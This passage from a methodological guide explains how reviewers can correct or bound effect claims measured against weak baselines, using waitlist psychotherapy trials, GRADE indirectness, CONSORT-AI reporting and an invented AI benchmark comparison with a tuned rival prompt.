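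When the gap is this uncertain, a reviewer can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a health service would pay for a chatbot that beats usual care by at least 0.2, and a waitlist trial reports 0.80. The gap would have to exceed 0.60, twice the psychotherapy figure, for the service to refuse. If the true effect in the trial is 0.51, the bottom of its interval, a gap above 0.31 would be enough. The decision to pay is therefore fairly safe if the best estimate is right, but not if the true effect is near the bottom of the interval.

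### Discounting twice

Reviewers often want to correct for publication bias too. In the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled, that correction reduced the average effect from 0.77 to 0.43, or by 44%. The same percentage reduction would lower the invented therapy's 0.80 to 0.45, and then subtracting the full gap of 0.29 would leave 0.16.

This probably removes some of the exaggeration twice. If journals favour waitlist trials with large effects, publication bias accounts for part of the 0.29 gap between waitlists and usual care. If the gap shrank by the same 44%, it would be 0.16, and the corrected effect would be 0.29 instead of 0.16. The size of the overlap is unknown, but publication bias does not seem to explain the whole gap, which remained significant after Cuijpers and colleagues' correction.

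The safest approach is to take the gap from an analysis that has already corrected for publication bias, then apply both corrections. If no such analysis exists, the reviewer can report the result with each correction separately and treat the combined figure as a pessimistic case. A correction for publication bias describes an average across many published trials, so it makes little sense for a single large trial whose researchers registered it in advance and would have published any result.

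### A worked correction for an AI score

For most AI benchmarks, nobody has estimated the average gap between weak and strong baselines across studies. An average from other studies would also be a poor guide to how much to discount a particular claim, because the effect of better tuning varies from case to case, as the work on optimisers and metric learning showed.

In this invented example, a company reports that its new system answers 72% of 500 questions correctly, 12 points more than a rival's 60%. The company ran the rival with its default prompt. The reviewer works for a firm that already uses the rival with a carefully written prompt, so the relevant baseline for the firm's decision is the rival with that prompt.

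The best option is to run that baseline. The reviewer improves the rival's prompt on separate practice questions, because tuning it on the 500 test questions would inflate its score. The reviewer should put about as much effort into this as the company put into its own system. The rival now scores 67%, so the baseline gap is 7 points and the new system leads by 5 points.

To see whether chance could explain a 5-point lead, the reviewer compares the systems question by question.

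| Invented results on 500 questions | Rival correct | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New system correct | 300 | 60 |
| New system wrong | 35 | 105 |

Only the 95 questions on which the systems differ affect the lead. The leading system answers 60 of them correctly and the other system answers 35, so the lead is (60 − 35) ÷ 500, or 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 8.8 points. A reviewer who had only the two percentages and treated them as results from separate sets of questions would get an interval of about −0.7 to 10.7, which includes zero. Publishing each system's answers to each question therefore makes a claim easier to defend as well as to check.

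*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, supports giving the rival its own prompt. It recommends always scoring answers the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another. It also recommends that evaluators record every prompt change and its effect. With such a record, a reader could tell how many attempts it took for the rival to reach 67%.

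A much simpler method is also worth running as a baseline, alongside a tuned rival. It might score 70%, and a language model can often write one in under an hour, as the automated baselines for scientific prediction tasks showed. If the claim compares the system with people instead, the checklist by Wei and colleagues covers what to ask about the test-takers.

### Bounding or narrowing the claim

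Sometimes the reviewer can't run anything, because the system is private or the test questions are secret. The reported lead may still be useful as an upper limit. Guyatt and colleagues describe a guideline panel that wanted to compare burosumab, a drug for an inherited bone disease, with the conventional treatment of phosphate and vitamin D, but found only a trial against placebo. The panel used the results as the maximum difference from conventional treatment and lowered its confidence in them. The firm could likewise conclude that the new system leads its own version of the rival by at most about 12 points. This is valid only if the firm's version is at least as strong as the one in the study, and the 12 points have their own margin of error.

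An indirect comparison may narrow the range. If one company's model beats an older model by 10 points and another company's beats the same older model by 6, the difference suggests a lead of 4. But this only works if both companies ran the older model the same way. If it scored 60% in one company's tests and 66% in the other's, they probably ran it differently, and that could account for the entire 4-point lead.

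If the reviewer can't estimate or bound the gap, they can only narrow the claim's wording. For example, "Our system outperforms its rival" becomes "our system scored 12 points higher than its rival with the default prompt on these 500 questions". The narrower claim needs no correction, but it may be of no use to the firm.

### Lowering certainty instead of the number

Guyatt and colleagues take another approach to a mismatched baseline, leaving the number unchanged but lowering their confidence in it. GRADE, the system they describe, rates the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. It uses "indirectness" to mean both indirect comparisons in a network and mismatches between the question and the studies. Core GRADE, a simplified version for single comparisons, covers only mismatches.

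The panel judges how likely each mismatch is to change the effect substantially. If a substantial change is likely, the panel lowers the certainty by one level, or occasionally two. Differences between patients seldom justify this, because the relative effects of treatments tend to be similar across groups. Comparators justify it more often, especially when a trial tests a new treatment against something worse than the best existing one. Guyatt and colleagues cite a review of 49 American trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Seven began enrolling patients in a control group after an earlier trial had shown that a better treatment existed, and drug companies were the main funders of all seven.

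Surrogate outcomes get the strictest treatment. These are measures that stand in for what patients care about, as bone density does for fractures. Most benchmark scores would count as surrogates, because an employer cares about finished work rather than exam questions. A benchmark result against an outdated rival would then have two serious mismatches, one in the outcome and one in the baseline.

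Whether a mismatch between groups weakens a claim also depends on which way it biases the result. Guyatt and colleagues discuss cancer trials that compared sunitinib with an older drug, interferon-alfa. Patients whose disease progressed on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib or related drugs, which should have made the two groups' results more alike. Sunitinib and related drugs still did better, so the switching gave no reason to doubt their superiority. Similarly, if people given a chatbot do better than a control group in which some people secretly used chatbots, the secret use is no reason to discount the claim that the chatbot helped.

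GRADE avoids false precision because a panel that can't estimate the gap doesn't have to put a number on it. But the inflated figure stays in the summary, and a reader may remember "0.80" and forget "moderate certainty". A reviewer can combine the approaches by reporting the corrected estimate with its wider interval. Also lowering the certainty rating because of the same comparator would count the same problem twice.

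### What reports have to disclose

All these methods depend on knowing what the control group received. The main reporting standard for clinical trials is CONSORT, a checklist that many medical journals endorse. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to it for trials of AI systems. Researchers who follow the extended checklist, CONSORT-AI, report the version of the algorithm, the skills its users need, how people interact with it and what errors it made.

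CONSORT-AI's additions to the 2010 CONSORT checklist concern the AI system being tested, not its comparator. An older item in the main checklist covers the comparator. Under that item, researchers must describe each group's treatment in enough detail for others to repeat it, including how and when people actually received it. If the control group uses an older chatbot or a rival model, a reviewer should ask for its version, settings and instructions too. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated the main checklist.

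*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 AI trials and found that the typical one met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items. Many did not report the algorithm version, and only 3 of the 52 journals explicitly endorsed or required the checklist. A high score also does not measure the strength of the comparator, since a trial could fully describe a waitlist comparator and meet every item.

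### Fixed discounts or case-by-case judgement

A fixed rule, such as taking a third off every effect measured against a waitlist, would be much quicker. Cuijpers and colleagues' average of 0.63 is about a third lower than their average of 0.95. A rule also treats all claims alike, so reviewers can't go easy on results they like.

For the invented therapy, the rule gives 0.53, almost the same as subtracting 0.29. But a smaller effect of 0.30 would become 0.20 by the rule and 0.01 by subtraction, and a reviewer can't tell from the evidence on waitlists which method is right for a particular treatment. Fixed percentages work even less well for accident rates, where the same change of baseline affects a small reduction far more than a large one.

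A fixed discount also assumes that baselines are always too weak. Kraiss, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions*, found many strong ones in trials of programmes that help people stop smoking. They asked the researchers behind 172 trials what each group had received, because published reports leave out, on average, about 70% of the information on what such programmes contain. From the 138 trials with complete data, they built a model that predicted how many people in a group would quit, based on the techniques, medication and contact time the group received. They then used the model to estimate how every programme would have done against the same seven comparators.

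In the published trials, self-help programmes raised the quit rate by an average of 6 percentage points. The model predicted that their quit rate would be 6 points lower than that of group counselling. The results for intensive counselling needed correcting upward, because researchers had usually tested it against other intensive support. Its published advantage was similar to that of self-help, but compared with no support, group counselling by psychologists roughly doubled the quit rate (a ratio of 2.06), while self-help raised it by a third. A fixed discount would have understated the benefit of the most effective programmes, which had been tested against the strongest alternatives.

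These are predictions, not trial results, and the model explained only 44% of the variation in quit rates. Collecting the missing information also took the researchers more than a year, and few reviewers could do the same for a single claim. Without such data, reviewers have to rely on judgement, and a sceptic can always find a stronger baseline or a larger gap. Kraiss and colleagues limited that freedom by publishing their analysis plan in advance. A reviewer can do something similar by writing down the baseline relevant to the decision, and the source of the gap, before looking at the result.

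A fixed discount is good enough for deciding which of fifty claims deserve a closer look. When a wrong decision would have serious consequences, the reviewer should estimate the gap for that case, show the result for a range of gaps, and allow the correction to go up as well as down.

### Questions for a reviewer

- What exactly did the AI system have to beat, and what tools, time and help did that baseline have?
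- What would the person making the decision use instead of the system?
- Does the headline figure compare two groups, or one group before and after?
- Who ran the baseline, and did they put as much effort into it as into the new system?
- Has anyone compared the system directly with the baseline that the decision needs?
- If not, where does the estimate of the gap come from, and how closely do those studies resemble this one?
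- How large would the gap have to be to change the decision?
- Does another correction, such as one for publication bias, already remove part of the gap?
- If nobody can estimate the gap, what narrower claim does the result support?
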